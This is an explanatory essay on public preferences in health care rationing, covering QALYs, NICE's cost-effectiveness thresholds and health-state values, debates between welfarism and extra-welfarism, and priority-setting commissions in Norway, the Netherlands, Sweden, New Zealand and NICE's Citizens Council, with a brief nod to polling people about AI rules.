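# Public preferences in health care rationing and what they teach about setting rules for AI

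## Rationing, QALYs and the ways the public is asked

Health care rationing means deciding who receives a treatment when not everyone who could benefit can have it. Every health system rations, whether by price, queue, doctors' discretion or written rules. Since about 1990, several systems have tried to write their rules down and to ask the public what they should contain. The US state of Oregon based a ranked list of treatments partly on survey answers, and the body that assesses medicines in England has put ethical questions to groups of lay people since 2002. The organisers want to know, for instance, whether the public thinks a sicker patient has a stronger claim than one who would gain more from treatment. It has been difficult to collect the answers and harder to turn them into rules.

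### Why health systems ration

Most rationing follows from a fixed budget. In England, taxes pay for the National Health Service (NHS) and ministers set the total. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) opened in 1999 amid complaints that access to a drug depended on a patient's postcode. It decides whether the NHS must fund a new medicine. A favourable decision binds the NHS to pay but brings no extra money, so some other service has to shrink. Very few of the 30 participants in a public dialogue that NICE commissioned in 2025 had realised this. The participants were more surprised that NICE does not know which services lose out. Some thought NICE could not make an informed ethical decision without knowing that.

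Organs are scarce for a different reason. The supply depends on donors, so more money buys few extra kidneys. Transplant services therefore keep a waiting list and an allocation rule, which is a written rule or formula for who receives a scarce resource, or in what order. Ventilators are usually plentiful, but in a pandemic a hospital may admit more patients who need one than it has machines. Staff may then have only hours to choose among patients who are all already in the hospital.

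When a kidney or a ventilator goes to one patient, doctors could often name the patient who went without. Nobody can name the people who lose from a budget decision, and many are not yet ill. NICE's *Our principles* still takes their needs into account, so it rejects the "rule of rescue", the urge to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost.

### The QALY, the threshold and opportunity cost

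To compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement, a health system needs a common unit. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: one year of life in full health, or a longer time in poorer health that counts as equal to it. Each state of health has a number, its utility, on a scale where 1 stands for full health and 0 for being dead. Multiplying the years in each state by the utility of that state, and adding up, gives the total:

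QALYs = (utility₁ × years₁) + (utility₂ × years₂) + …

Five years at a utility of 1 make 5 QALYs, and five years at 0.5 make 2.5. Utilities can fall below zero for health states that people judge worse than death.

The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. Suppose a treatment costs £10,000 more than current care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for one year. The patient gains half a QALY, so a full QALY costs £10,000 ÷ 0.5, or £20,000. Until April 2026, NICE's normal threshold range was £20,000 to £30,000, which put the treatment at the bottom of the range. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, so the same treatment falls well below the threshold.

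Whether £20,000 is a good price depends on what the money would have done elsewhere. Opportunity cost is the health that other patients lose when money or organs go to one use and not another. Economists estimate it by relating NHS spending to health outcomes, and Naci (2026), a health policy researcher, puts it at about £15,000 per additional QALY. At that rate, the £10,000 in the example would have produced two-thirds of a QALY for other patients, while the treatment produces half a QALY. Patients as a whole therefore lose a sixth of a QALY, although the treated patient is better off and those who lose out will probably never know.

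Naci concludes that paying more than £15,000 per QALY for new drugs does more harm than good. Jordan, writing for the drug makers' trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, rejects this conclusion and challenges assumptions behind it in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* If Naci's estimate is even roughly right, both NICE's old threshold range and its new one lie entirely above the break-even point.

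The government announced on 1 December 2025 that the range would go up anyway, and the chief executive of NICE (2025) said that the rise aimed to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy. A minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) describes the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. NICE mentions that the health department held a consultation early in 2026, but the two governments had already agreed the figures. Public opinion played little visible part. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. The trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, as Marshall (2026) reported in November in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*. Neither figure subtracts the patients who lose out because money for the change comes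 from their services.

### The default: a QALY is a QALY

The QALY measures how much health a treatment produces, but not who receives it. The NICE methods manual (2026) sets a default rule that an extra QALY has the same weight whoever receives it, "except in specific circumstances". Under this rule, a healthy year for a surgeon counts as much as one for a prisoner, and a tenth of a QALY for each of ten people counts as much as a whole QALY for one person. The debate about public preferences in rationing is about when to depart from this rule.

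Under the default rule, weighting each QALY equally means that people can receive unequal weight. Suppose a cure for a fatal illness gives a 30-year-old another 50 years and an 80-year-old another eight. The younger patient's cure counts for about six times as much, even without any added preference for the young. Similarly, saving someone who will live with a lasting impairment at a utility of 0.6 produces fewer QALYs per year than saving someone who will live in full health. A public that wanted every life saved to count the same would therefore be asking to depart from the rule, as would a public that wanted to give youth more weight than the rule already does.

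NICE departs from the default in a few cases. Its severity modifier gives QALYs more weight when the condition is severe, and for ultra-rare diseases it accepts prices of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. It does not give patients a weaker claim to treatment because their own behaviour may have caused their illness.

### Two questions that sound alike

Researchers ask the public both how bad a state of health is and who should have priority. People often confuse these two questions, partly because the answers to both can be used in the same calculation.

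The first supplies the utilities. Patients describe their own health on a short questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels of severity for each, which makes 3,125 possible states. The general public then puts values on those states. Some participants in the 2025 dialogue wanted the values to come instead from people who have the condition, especially when it is rare.

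The values now in use come from *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026), which drew on interviews with 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom. The interviewers used time trade-off, in which people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid poor health. Someone who considers seven years in full health as good as ten years in a given state values that state at 0.7. Each person valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a plain-language summary from ISPOR, the health economics society whose journal published the study. The interviews covered 102 states in total, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. The worst possible state had a value of −0.567.

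Respondents in such an interview imagine only their own lives, yet their answers shift money between groups of patients. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports what happened when analysts reworked 39 past NICE decisions, replacing a set of values from the 1990s with the new ones. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that relieve other conditions without affecting length of life, such as treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, it rose by a median of 59%. The analysts did not design the sample to represent NICE's whole caseload, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely.

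The new values, which NICE has used since 27 August 2026, tend to place illness nearer to full health. When Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) scored the same survey responses both ways in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, the average was 0.891 with the new values and 0.833 with NICE's former method. If the value of an illness rises from 0.6 to 0.7, a drug that gives a patient one more year with the illness produces 0.7 of a QALY instead of 0.6, and its cost per QALY falls by about 14%. A drug that removes the illness for a year produces only 0.3 instead of 0.4, so its cost per QALY rises by a third. The change therefore favours drugs that extend life with an illness over drugs that relieve it, although nobody in the 1,200 interviews said that cancer patients should come before people with migraine.

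The question about priority directly elicits that kind of judgement, called a distributive preference, which is a person's view of how to share benefits among others, as distinct from what they want for themselves. In the 2025 dialogue, participants strongly favoured giving extra weight to treatments that prevent severe illness. Most opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups because they thought the NHS should treat people equally whatever their background. A few younger participants from minority ethnic backgrounds thought such weighting essential to fair health care, a disagreement that time trade-off questions would not have revealed.

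An answer to one question also cannot substitute for an answer to the other. Someone who values a health state at 0.5 has described a trade-off involving years of their own life. Under QALY arithmetic, restoring two people from that state to full health for a year is then exactly as good as giving one healthy year to a person who would otherwise die. The respondent was not asked about that comparison and may well disagree with it. Cheng and colleagues note that recent critics doubt whether valuations of this kind can support comparisons between people at all. That doubt applies equally to the old and new values, and it is one reason researchers developed separate methods for asking about priority.

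### Surveys, juries and public comment

A survey reaches hundreds or thousands of people, each answering alone. Researchers usually choose them to resemble the population; Rowen and colleagues matched their sample on age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Surveys appeal strongly to a body that has to write a rule because they produce numbers that can go straight into a formula, but numbers from careless interviews look much like numbers from careful ones. NICE declined to use an earlier set of values for England, from 996 respondents, after independent reviewers raised concerns about how some interviews were conducted and about the modelling. Cheng and colleagues describe those findings as still in dispute. Survey respondents also tend to have little chance to learn about the subject first, and they can choose only among the options the researchers offer.

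A citizens' jury is a small, deliberately diverse group of lay people who hear evidence, discuss a question and report a view. NICE set up a standing Citizens Council in 2002. Its successor, NICE Listens, recruits a new group for each topic and gives it time to learn before the discussion starts, according to NICE's *25 years of helping to get the best care to people fast*. The 2025 dialogue was of this kind, with 30 members who had ten hours over four workshops and access to experts with differing views. Of these members, 23 attended throughout. Such groups provide reasons and conditions more than numbers. Many members accepted from the start that severe conditions deserved extra weight, but after learning about opportunity cost, many wanted NICE to use that weight sparingly, for highly effective treatments. Their views were still not entirely consistent, as some wanted a higher threshold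 but also worried about what higher spending would displace. A group of 30 cannot show how common a view is nationally, but it gives some idea of what people come to think once they know that money spent on one treatment is not available for others.

In a public comment period, anyone may send views on a draft rule. Respondents choose themselves, and people with something at stake, such as manufacturers, patient groups and clinicians, have the most reason to respond. NICE took comments on the new health-state values for six weeks in April and May 2026. Its response form listed ten kinds of respondent, with industry first and "member of the public" ninth. NICE asked whether it had considered all the relevant evidence and whether its changes to two technical manuals were appropriate, which few people outside the field could have answered. Public comment yields objections, corrections and warnings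 about consequences that the drafters missed. When NICE consults on a draft recommendation about a medicine, its manual directs the committee to read the comments against the evidence and amend the draft if appropriate, so one comment that identifies an error may matter more than many that repeat the same complaint.

Designers of allocation algorithms and developers of AI models have recently begun to poll people on what their systems should do. Health care has more than thirty years' experience of such exercises, and in many of them the organisers did not know how to use the answers.

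## Deciding what authority public preferences should have

Before a health system asks the public which patients should come first, someone has to decide how much the answers will count. A rule-maker could treat them as binding, like a referendum result, weigh them alongside clinical evidence and moral argument, or use them only as information about what people will tolerate. Organisers often skip that decision. Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023) point out in *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* that researchers have run many surveys on health care priorities but rarely explain what the results would mean for the choice of a rule.

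Health economists have argued about a version of this problem since at least the 1970s. They disagree about whose values an analysis should include, but a poll would not be binding under any of their main positions.

### Welfarism, extra-welfarism and the decision maker

Mainstream economists judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they prefer. In *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism* (2008), Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues break this approach into four assumptions. These are that people rank their options and choose the one they like best, that each person is the best judge of what is good for them, that actions matter only through their outcomes, and that the goodness of a situation depends only on the utility of the individuals in it. The last assumption gives welfarism its name. Utility here means how far people get what they prefer, not the 0-to-1 score for a state of health.

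Under the Pareto principle, welfarists regard a change as clearly an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. Rationing decisions nearly always fail this test, because somebody goes without. Analysts therefore tend to use a weaker test, which asks whether the winners gain more than the losers lose, measured by what each would pay. This test can be used in a tax-funded system, and Donaldson's *Willingness to Pay* (2011) considers how both patients and the public value care that everyone finances together. But what people would pay depends on their wealth. The health economist Anthony Culyer borrows an example from Uwe Reinhardt in a chapter of Mason and Towse's *The Ideas and Influence of Alan Williams* (2008). In it, economists call an allocation efficient although poor and sickly baby Smith gets a small fraction of the care that rich and healthy baby Chen gets.

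Welfarists also have a strong argument. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that any method that gives independent weight to something other than utility will sometimes favour a policy that everyone likes less. Extra-welfarists are willing to give such weight. Brouwer and colleagues think some features might make a society better because they are right, whether or not people prefer them.

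An extra-welfarist can count utility, but also health, freedom from pain or the ability to get about. Culyer developed the approach from the work of Amartya Sen, who argued that economists should look at what people are able to do and be, and not only at how they feel about what they have. One reason is that people adapt. Someone who has learned to smile through a disability still has a claim to help, even if their utility is high. Brouwer and colleagues list four departures from welfarism:

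- Analysts may count outcomes other than utility.
- The values may come from people whom the decision does not affect.
- Analysts may weight outcomes by need, desert or some other moral consideration.
- They may compare one person's health directly with another's.

Extra-welfarism usually measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and *Maximisation in extra-welfarism* criticises the approach for considering only health in practice. Brouwer and colleagues regard maximising health as only one application of extra-welfarism.

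This freedom means that someone has to choose which outcomes count and by how much. Brouwer and colleagues do not think economists are equipped to do it. The candidates they list include officials, "wise women", the general public, an elected committee and a citizens' jury. In 1978, Robert Sugden and Alan Williams had given this role to "the decision maker", usually a politician or official with formal responsibility. The decision maker states the objective, and the analyst works out how to achieve as much of it as possible within the budget. Culyer bases the decision maker's authority on legitimacy, for example from having won an election, but this basis is not very stable, since different ministers want different things. The 2026 rise in NICE's threshold range more or less followed Sugden and Williams's division of roles, with ministers setting the figures and NICE applying them.

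### The same answer under each approach

*Treatment costs and priority setting in health care* (McKie, Shrimpton and colleagues, 2009) describes a study in Victoria, Australia, that asked 41 people in six discussion groups to imagine sitting on a hospital committee with $12 million to spend on two groups of equally ill patients. Treatment cost $40,000 per person for Disease 1 and $20,000 for Disease 2. Spending everything on Disease 2 would treat 600 people, but only three participants chose this. The most popular option, with 14 votes, treated 500 people, 400 with Disease 2 and 100 with Disease 1. Those who wanted this kind of compromise were adamant that patients with the more expensive disease should not lose all chance of treatment.

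A welfarist would start from the patients rather than the committee. Moving from the first option to the popular one takes treatment away from 200 people and gives it to 100 others, so the Pareto principle cannot rank the two, but the money test can. If every patient would pay $50,000 for treatment, the popular option loses $5 million of value. The participants' wish to leave nobody without a chance counts only if they or other taxpayers would pay for it. With five million taxpayers, an average of just over $1 each would be enough to make the popular option better on this test. So welfarists, who give the most authority to people's preferences about their own lives, give very little to people's views on how to treat others.

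An extra-welfarist could use the answer more directly, as a reason to put extra weight on the health of patients who are expensive to treat. The arithmetic turns out to be awkward. Let *w* be the weight on treating one person with Disease 1, and *n* the number of those people who get treatment. Each of them takes the place of two people with Disease 2, so the weighted total is

*wn* + (600 − 2*n*) = 600 + (*w* − 2)*n*

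The total is highest when *n* is zero if *w* is below 2, and when the whole budget goes to Disease 1 if *w* is above 2. At exactly 2, every split gives the same total. No fixed weight therefore ranks the participants' favourite split above every other. They seem to have wanted a guaranteed share for the expensive group, or a weight that shrinks as more of that group get treatment. An analyst who simply applied a fixed weight would misrepresent their preferences.

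Under the decision-maker approach, the minister receives the result as advice. A minister who has told the hospital to produce as much health as possible can read it and still fund only Disease 2. Another minister might decide that every patient group must have some access, and the analysts would then look for the cheapest way to provide it.

### Why listen to the public, and why not

The simplest argument for listening to the public is that it pays for health care. One of McKie and colleagues' participants said taxpayers should "expect to be looked after by the public health system". The public also bears the risk, since nearly anyone might need an expensive drug one day. Citizens are therefore a bit like members of an insurance scheme who agree on the terms before they know who will claim. The comparison works less well for people who already have a costly disease, and a majority could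 easily outvote them.

This argument also has a practical version. Gustavsson and Lindblom suggest that if a rule loses support over time, citizens may become less willing to pay tax for health care and staff less willing to work in it. Even a rule-maker who gives public opinion no moral authority would want to know about this risk.

Another argument is that moral questions have no technical answer. A clinical trial can show how many people a treatment saves, but not whether to treat 100 expensive patients instead of 200 cheaper ones. If the public does not make that judgement, someone else will, and their values may be different. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian study in which the general population mostly ranked principles of equity highest, such as need and time spent waiting. Health professionals mostly preferred principles of utility, such as giving the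 better organs to those likely to survive longest. It also cites a German interview study in which patients and their representatives prioritised people with a higher life expectancy, so lay people do not always favour equity over utility.

Philosophers object that even if a survey finds that 80% of people favour a rule, it does not follow that the rule is right. Gustavsson and Lindblom accept this, but reply that moral reasoning has to start from somebody's judgements, and that a philosopher's judgement deserves no more weight than anyone else's if both have thought carefully. They rely on "reflective equilibrium", a method John Rawls made famous, in which people revise their judgements about cases and their general principles in light of each other until they fit together. People can use survey answers in this process and still end up rejecting them.

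One of their examples comes from the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. Suppose Jack has an even chance of developing a slight impairment or a very severe one, and must choose now between two preventive drugs. The first would restore him to full health if he developed the slight impairment, and the second would make the very severe impairment merely severe. In the surveys that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite, respondents were indifferent between the drugs. Now suppose that half of a group will certainly develop the slight impairment and the other half the very severe one. Here respondents strongly preferred to help the second half, although the possible gains were the same. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that it matters in itself when some people are worse off than others, and count this against theories that consider only how badly off each person is. Bognar (2012), in *Empirical and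 Armchair Ethics*, questions whether the surveys support their argument. Treating survey answers as evidence that philosophers can dispute seems a reasonable way to use public opinion. The objection about "ought" defeats the idea that a survey should be binding, but it doesn't rule out using surveys as evidence.

Majorities can also be prejudiced. Public support for a racist policy is little or no evidence about whether the policy is right, as Gustavsson and Lindblom note. They propose filtering out judgements that rest mainly on self-interest, prejudice or ignorance. Researchers can recruit people from different social groups, inform the more powerful about the needs of the less powerful, and give everyone time to think. McKie and colleagues hope that discussion makes people examine their own preferences for selfishness and bias, though they concede that no procedure can rule out objectionable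 answers. Whoever does the filtering also holds part of the authority that the survey was supposed to give to the public. For example, some of McKie and colleagues' participants wanted to take smoking into account, which one researcher might class as prejudice and another as a legitimate view about responsibility.

Patients make a different complaint, that they know illness better than the public does. People who have never had a condition may imagine only its worst days. But patients adapt to an illness and may rate it closer to full health than the public does. A cure then produces fewer QALYs, so patients' own ratings can weaken the case for funding their treatment. Drugs that relieve illness lost ground under NICE's new health-state values for the same reason. The patients' complaint is strongest on how bad an illness is and weaker on who should come first, because people with one disease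 have no special knowledge of the others and have a stake in the answer.

In *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that the burden of disease consists in its consequences for health, not well-being. *Valuing Health* (2015) rejects the premise of the debate over whose preferences to use, arguing that health should not be valued by people's preferences. A preference between two states of health is a conclusion that is only as good as the beliefs and reasoning behind it. Survey respondents usually have little experience of the states in question and little time to consider them, and averaging their answers does not fix this. Hausman thinks governments should instead look at why ill health is a public concern, chiefly how much it limits what people can do and how much suffering it causes.

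Hausman is persuasive about how thin the evidence from quick interviews is, but if we gave up using public preferences, someone would still have to weigh a loss of mobility against pain. Schroeder's *Value Choices in Summary Measures of Population Health* (2017), written for a journal symposium on Hausman's book, argues that the value choices in measures such as the QALY go far beyond those that people generally recognise.

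The public does not seem to want preferences to decide everything either. McKie and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which five groups, ranging from randomly selected citizens to experts, ranked four kinds of information for use in health and social care decisions. All five put preferences last, behind needs, benefits and costs. In a survey of 743 Australians by Richardson, McKie and Olsen (2017), 77.4% wanted resources allocated according to health outcomes and 11.6% according to willingness to pay. This is uncomfortable for welfarists, since most people apparently prefer not to have their preferences used in the welfarist way. But citing the survey as proof against welfarism assumes that public opinion has the authority in dispute.

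Rule-makers who want to follow public preferences might not find a single rule to follow. In *An explorative study of "preferred" health care decision rules*, Oliver (2009) interviewed 50 people, mostly postgraduate students, and gave them five choices, each between two patients with different lifetimes of health. The most common decision rule varied substantially from one choice to the next. Cookson and Dolan discuss a study of small-group discussions in which the public seemed to support a mixture of need, equality and the greatest total benefit. They suggest that philosophers should work on a coherent theory that fits such opinions.

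### Empirical ethics

Richardson and McKie (2005), in *Empiricism, ethics and orthodox economic theory*, defend "empirical ethics", which gives survey answers weight only after they have been criticized. They complain that economists have imposed objectives on the public instead of finding out what people want. They admire Sen's alternative but doubt that it is practical, because there are so many things a person might be able to do or be, and little guidance on how to weight them.

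*Achieving Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in Sub-Saharan Africa (SSA)*, a review of such frameworks, describes how the procedure would work. Researchers ask a sample of the population about its values, and ethicists analyse and criticise the answers. The ethicists "launder" any value that would lead to abhorrent results, such as racism or sexism, by correcting it or leaving it out. They then return to the public, and the exchange can go through several rounds. Researchers turn the values into numbers that they can use to weight one health outcome against another.

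The hospital budget exercise shows what the early rounds might look like. An economist could suspect that participants did not realise that each expensive patient displaced two others. The researchers therefore showed them how many people would go untreated under each option, but support for putting cheaper patients first did not grow. Nine of the 41 participants had favoured it as a general principle, and only three spent the whole budget that way after seeing the figures, though the wider choice of options may explain some of the drop. An ethicist could then press participants about hope. If half of the 1,200 patients had each disease, the most popular option gave a person with Disease 1 a one in six chance of treatment and cut the chance for a person with Disease 2 from certainty to two in three. A view that survived this challenge would have a better claim to influence a rule than a first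 reaction.

It is less clear when the exchange should stop. If the ethicists keep sending a view back until the public gives it up, the ethicists are making the rule. If the public keeps its view, someone still has to decide whose view prevails.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, started in 1997 from the expectation that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about rationing. They therefore asked what would make a decision legitimate even to those who lose by it. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", consists of four conditions on the process:

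1. Publicity: the body that sets limits publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms that everyone could accept, would consider relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the body reconsiders when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

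NICE drew on these conditions in its guidance on social value judgements. Culyer, in Mason and Towse, also supports the first condition, arguing that people will never believe an outcome was the best available, however good it is, if it came from a secret process.

A hospital committee that chose the participants' favourite option would have to publish the split and give patients who were refused treatment a reason to accept it. The principle that no group of patients should be left without any chance might be such a reason, but the fact that 14 people liked the split best is not. If the price of treating Disease 1 then halved, a patient could ask the committee to reconsider, and someone outside the committee would check that it did. In this scheme, asking the public is a way to discover reasons and learn which ones people find relevant, and the number who hold a view matters much less.

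Daniels and Sabin's four conditions may permit too many policies. McKie and colleagues' participants defended every option they chose as fair, except first come, first served. Some thought it fair to treat as many people as possible, others to spend the same amount on each disease, and others to treat the same number of people with each. A fair-minded person could accept the reasons for any of these, so a committee could adopt any of them and still meet the conditions.

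Gustavsson and Lindblom advise caution about using public opinion to break a tie between opposing arguments. One reason is that public values may already have shaped those arguments, and using the values again would count them twice. They also think that anyone who appeals to democracy to break the tie has to explain why democracy should matter only when everything else is equal.

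## Choosing who asks and who decides: national commissions and NICE's Citizens Council

Between 1987 and 1993, Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and New Zealand each appointed a body to work out how its health system should set priorities. Norway had growing waiting lists, and new insurance legislation required the Dutch to decide what every citizen's package should include. In England, NICE recruited a standing panel of lay people in 2002. All these bodies considered public discussion important, but they gave the public very different amounts of work.

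### Commissions that wrote principles

The Dutch government set up its Committee on Choices in Health Care, usually known as the Dunning committee, in 1990. *Priority setting in health care* (Sabik and Lie, 2008), a comparison of eight health systems, lists health professionals among the committee's members but no lay people. The cabinet had decided that year to put about 95% of available services into the publicly funded package. The committee thought the country could guarantee essential services only if it dropped others, and it proposed four tests, known as Dunning's funnel. A service had to be necessary, effective, worth its cost, and hard for people to pay for themselves. Routine dental care for adults failed only the last test.

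The committee drew on public meetings and surveys, and planned a long programme of media debate and meetings with women, older people and patient groups. Its tests still removed very little from the package, because it had defined "necessary" so broadly that almost any treatment with some medical benefit qualified, and because political pressure made it hard for ministers to take anything out.

The tests have lasted better than this suggests. According to *Under careful construction*, a study of Dutch coverage decisions, the National Health Care Institute now advises the health minister based on effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, feasibility and necessity. Necessity depends partly on whether individuals could afford the treatment, so it still covers Dunning's question about private payment. The institute also holds a separate meeting for a "societal weighing" of the evidence, which is the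 subject of *Necessity under construction*.

In 1992 Sweden asked a commission of experts and members of parliament from all the major parties to set principles for rationing health care. The commission produced three: human dignity, need and solidarity, and cost-efficiency. It rejected QALYs and allowed cost to decide only between treatments for the same condition, such as a titanium hip joint and a cheaper steel one that wears out sooner. Officials therefore could not use the principles to choose between a hip replacement and a cancer drug on grounds of cost.

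Public opinion had almost no role in the first Swedish commission's work. A second commission, convened in 1994, paid it more attention, drawing on four surveys and holding five regional conferences, but Sweden already had its principles by then. Many people took the lack of conflict between the parties on the first commission as a sign that it had avoided the hard questions.

The Norwegian government asked the first Lønning commission (1987) to study how the country's health care already set priorities and, if existing practice was acceptable, to build on it. According to *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*, the commission found severity, equality, waiting time and cost-effectiveness relevant, though Sabik and Lie say it ranked treatments by severity alone.

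In 1997 a second Lønning commission added expected benefit and cost-effectiveness to the criteria and tried to quantify them. It defined a core service as one for a disease with more than a 5–10% risk of death within five years, where treatment raised the chance of surviving that long by more than 10% and the cost was reasonable for the benefit. The commission wanted groups of clinicians to set priorities within their own specialties, but ten years later no such groups had issued recommendations. The Norwegian commissions included lay people and discussed the need to educate the public. Denmark's ethics council, which did similar work in 1996, went further and held public meetings.

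### Norway's criteria become law

Norwegian governments appointed five commissions on priority setting between 1985 and 2018, according to *Priority setting at the clinical level*. After work by the Norheim committee and the Magnussen group, a 2016 government white paper to parliament confirmed three criteria. A treatment gets higher priority the more benefit it brings, the fewer resources it uses and the more severe the condition is. The Norwegian government's *Nytte, ressurs og alvorlighet* kept these criteria in 2021. Decision makers have to consider all three together, as *Attitudes towards priority setting in the norwegian health care system* explains. The criteria are now law, roughly thirty years after the first Lønning commission.

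Norwegian law does not set how much to pay for a year of healthy life. The directors of the four regional health trusts and one patient representative make the final decision on new hospital treatments. The Norheim and Magnussen groups used an opportunity cost of 275,000 kroner per QALY, derived from an English study. Although Norway spent decades debating its principles in public reports, it relied on this borrowed figure, which can determine whether a patient gets a drug. In Stortinget's *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, a 2025 report by the Norwegian parliament's health committee, the Centre Party complained that the country's health directorate had used 588,000 kroner in 2012. Most of the committee wanted a new estimate based on Norwegian data.

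The parliamentary committee was examining the most recent white paper, *Helse for alle* ("Health for all"), in which the government keeps the three criteria and promises a national council on priorities. Three expert groups had helped to prepare it. The committee heard from 28 organisations at a hearing in May 2025 and received 30 written submissions. Members from three opposition parties complained that the government had presented the paper on the last possible date in the parliamentary term, without first appointing a public commission, and had in practice limited public debate. They had political reasons to complain, but the text was already finished when the public commented on it. The white paper does not cover public health measures, for which a separate commission recommended four criteria of its own in the Norwegian government's *NOU 2025* (2025).

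### Starting from services in New Zealand

New Zealand's core services committee, first appointed in 1993, started from the services the country already funded. Sabik and Lie list health professionals but no lay representatives among its members. The committee refused to draw up a ranked list like Oregon's. Instead it looked for waste and for unequal provision, for example between Māori and other New Zealanders or between town and country, and set criteria for who was eligible for particular services. It discussed its principles (effectiveness, efficiency, equity and acceptability) while deciding what to recommend. It also held public meetings on discussion documents and used the public's views in its advice.

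The committee met every year and could return to a question. In 1996 it recommended against screening the whole population for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test. It began a review in 2001 and gave the same advice in 2004.

Sabik and Lie conclude that bodies with some power over what a health system provides have affected policy, while commissions that wrote abstract principles have had little direct effect. Norway's later law weakens the claim about abstract principles. The comparison was also likely to favour New Zealand, because it is easier to check whether a government followed advice on a screening test than to trace the influence of a principle like "solidarity". On participation, they found that even New Zealand left the decisions largely to experts, with few if any possibilities for appeal.

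### How the Citizens Council worked

By the early 2000s NICE had turned down a flu drug and was resisting drugs for multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's disease. The government worried about whether the public understood why NICE was needed. Atkinson and Sheard's history *NICE* (2025), based partly on 65 interviews, traces the Citizens Council to this worry and to the citizens' juries that British think tanks had tried in the 1990s.

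NICE's leaders wanted lay people to deliberate, but not to second-guess the committees that assessed individual medicines. So they gave the Council general questions whose answers could inform NICE's methods, and put patient representatives on the committees. Norman Daniels, whose conditions for a fair process NICE had adopted, disliked this arrangement. According to Peter Littlejohns, one of the NICE officials involved, Daniels thought deliberation was genuine only if the public took part in individual decisions.

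NICE advertised for Council members in August 2002 in eight national newspapers and more than 70 regional ones. About 35,000 people expressed interest and 4,437 returned application forms, for 30 places. An outside agency chose a group that resembled the population in gender, age, social class, ethnicity, disability and region, and nobody with a professional stake in health care could join. NICE had considered drawing names at random from the electoral register but decided against it, so the Council consisted only of people who had chosen to apply.

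Council members were paid and served fixed terms. They met for two days at a time, twice a year at first and later once a year, in front of public observers. *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016), a presentation by NICE's chair at the time, describes the procedure. Topics usually came from NICE's advisory committees when they ran into a moral question. Members heard from experts who disagreed, did exercises and discussed the issue. NICE then published a report of their views for comment, and its board discussed the report and comments before deciding how to use them.

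Atkinson and Sheard's history and the list of reports that NICE has published show the range of topics:

- Clinical need (2002): what NICE should take into account when judging it.
- Age (2003): whether it should affect decisions about treatment.
- Health inequalities (2006): how NICE should deal with them.
- Incentives (2010): their use to improve people's health.
- Future costs and benefits (2011): how NICE should assess them.
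- Social care (2013): which aspects of benefit, cost and need should shape guidance.
- Equity and efficiency (2014): which values matter when the two conflict.
- Care records (2015): the ethics of using anonymised patient information to evaluate treatment.

### What the observers saw

Open University researchers studied the Council for NICE and attended four meetings between 2002 and 2004. For the first meeting, in Salford, NICE asked the members, "What should NICE take into account when making decisions about clinical need?" On the second morning, they made the facilitators leave and tried to work out for themselves what they were there to do. Staff later told the story as proof that the Council was independent, but it also suggests that the 30 members, who were strangers to one another, had no idea what an answer to such a question would look like.

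When experts spoke, members tended to behave like students. They may have learned a good deal this way, but people in that role don't often object that the question itself is wrong.

The group also avoided some disagreements. At one meeting a member complained that people bring up ethnicity and disability when it suits them, and most of the others clapped loudly. The facilitators postponed discussion of the remark, and members tended to avoid the subject afterwards. The observers found that the four members from black and minority ethnic backgrounds spoke significantly less than average. Four people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the applause gave these four an obvious reason to keep quiet. NICE's project manager saw such uncomfortable moments as a necessary part of learning what people thought.

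In *Reframing citizen deliberation*, Davies, Barnett and Wetherell (2006) report the Open University team's verdict that the first four reports would disappoint anyone looking for the values of ordinary citizens, set out and reconciled by reasoning. Members had enjoyed the work, and NICE, though unsure at first, found uses for the reports.

The Council's reports may not have changed much. Littlejohns remembered that the teams assessing medicines already had their own procedures and did not want to take "woolly social values into account". Culyer and Michael Rawlins, NICE's first chair, wrote in 2004 that the Council had influenced NICE's thinking about age. But Culyer later told Atkinson and Sheard that he didn't think the board had ever changed very much because of the Council. He valued the Council as reassurance that the board had the right approach.

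Reassurance is useful only if the board would have acted on the opposite answer. Opposition politicians suspected from the start that the board would not, and one of them called the Council a "figleaf". The Council was also expensive, costing just under £470,000 between 2002 and 2004. Atkinson and Sheard say it last met in 2014, although NICE's list includes the report from November 2015. NICE never formally abolished it.

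### Social value judgements and the 2020 principles

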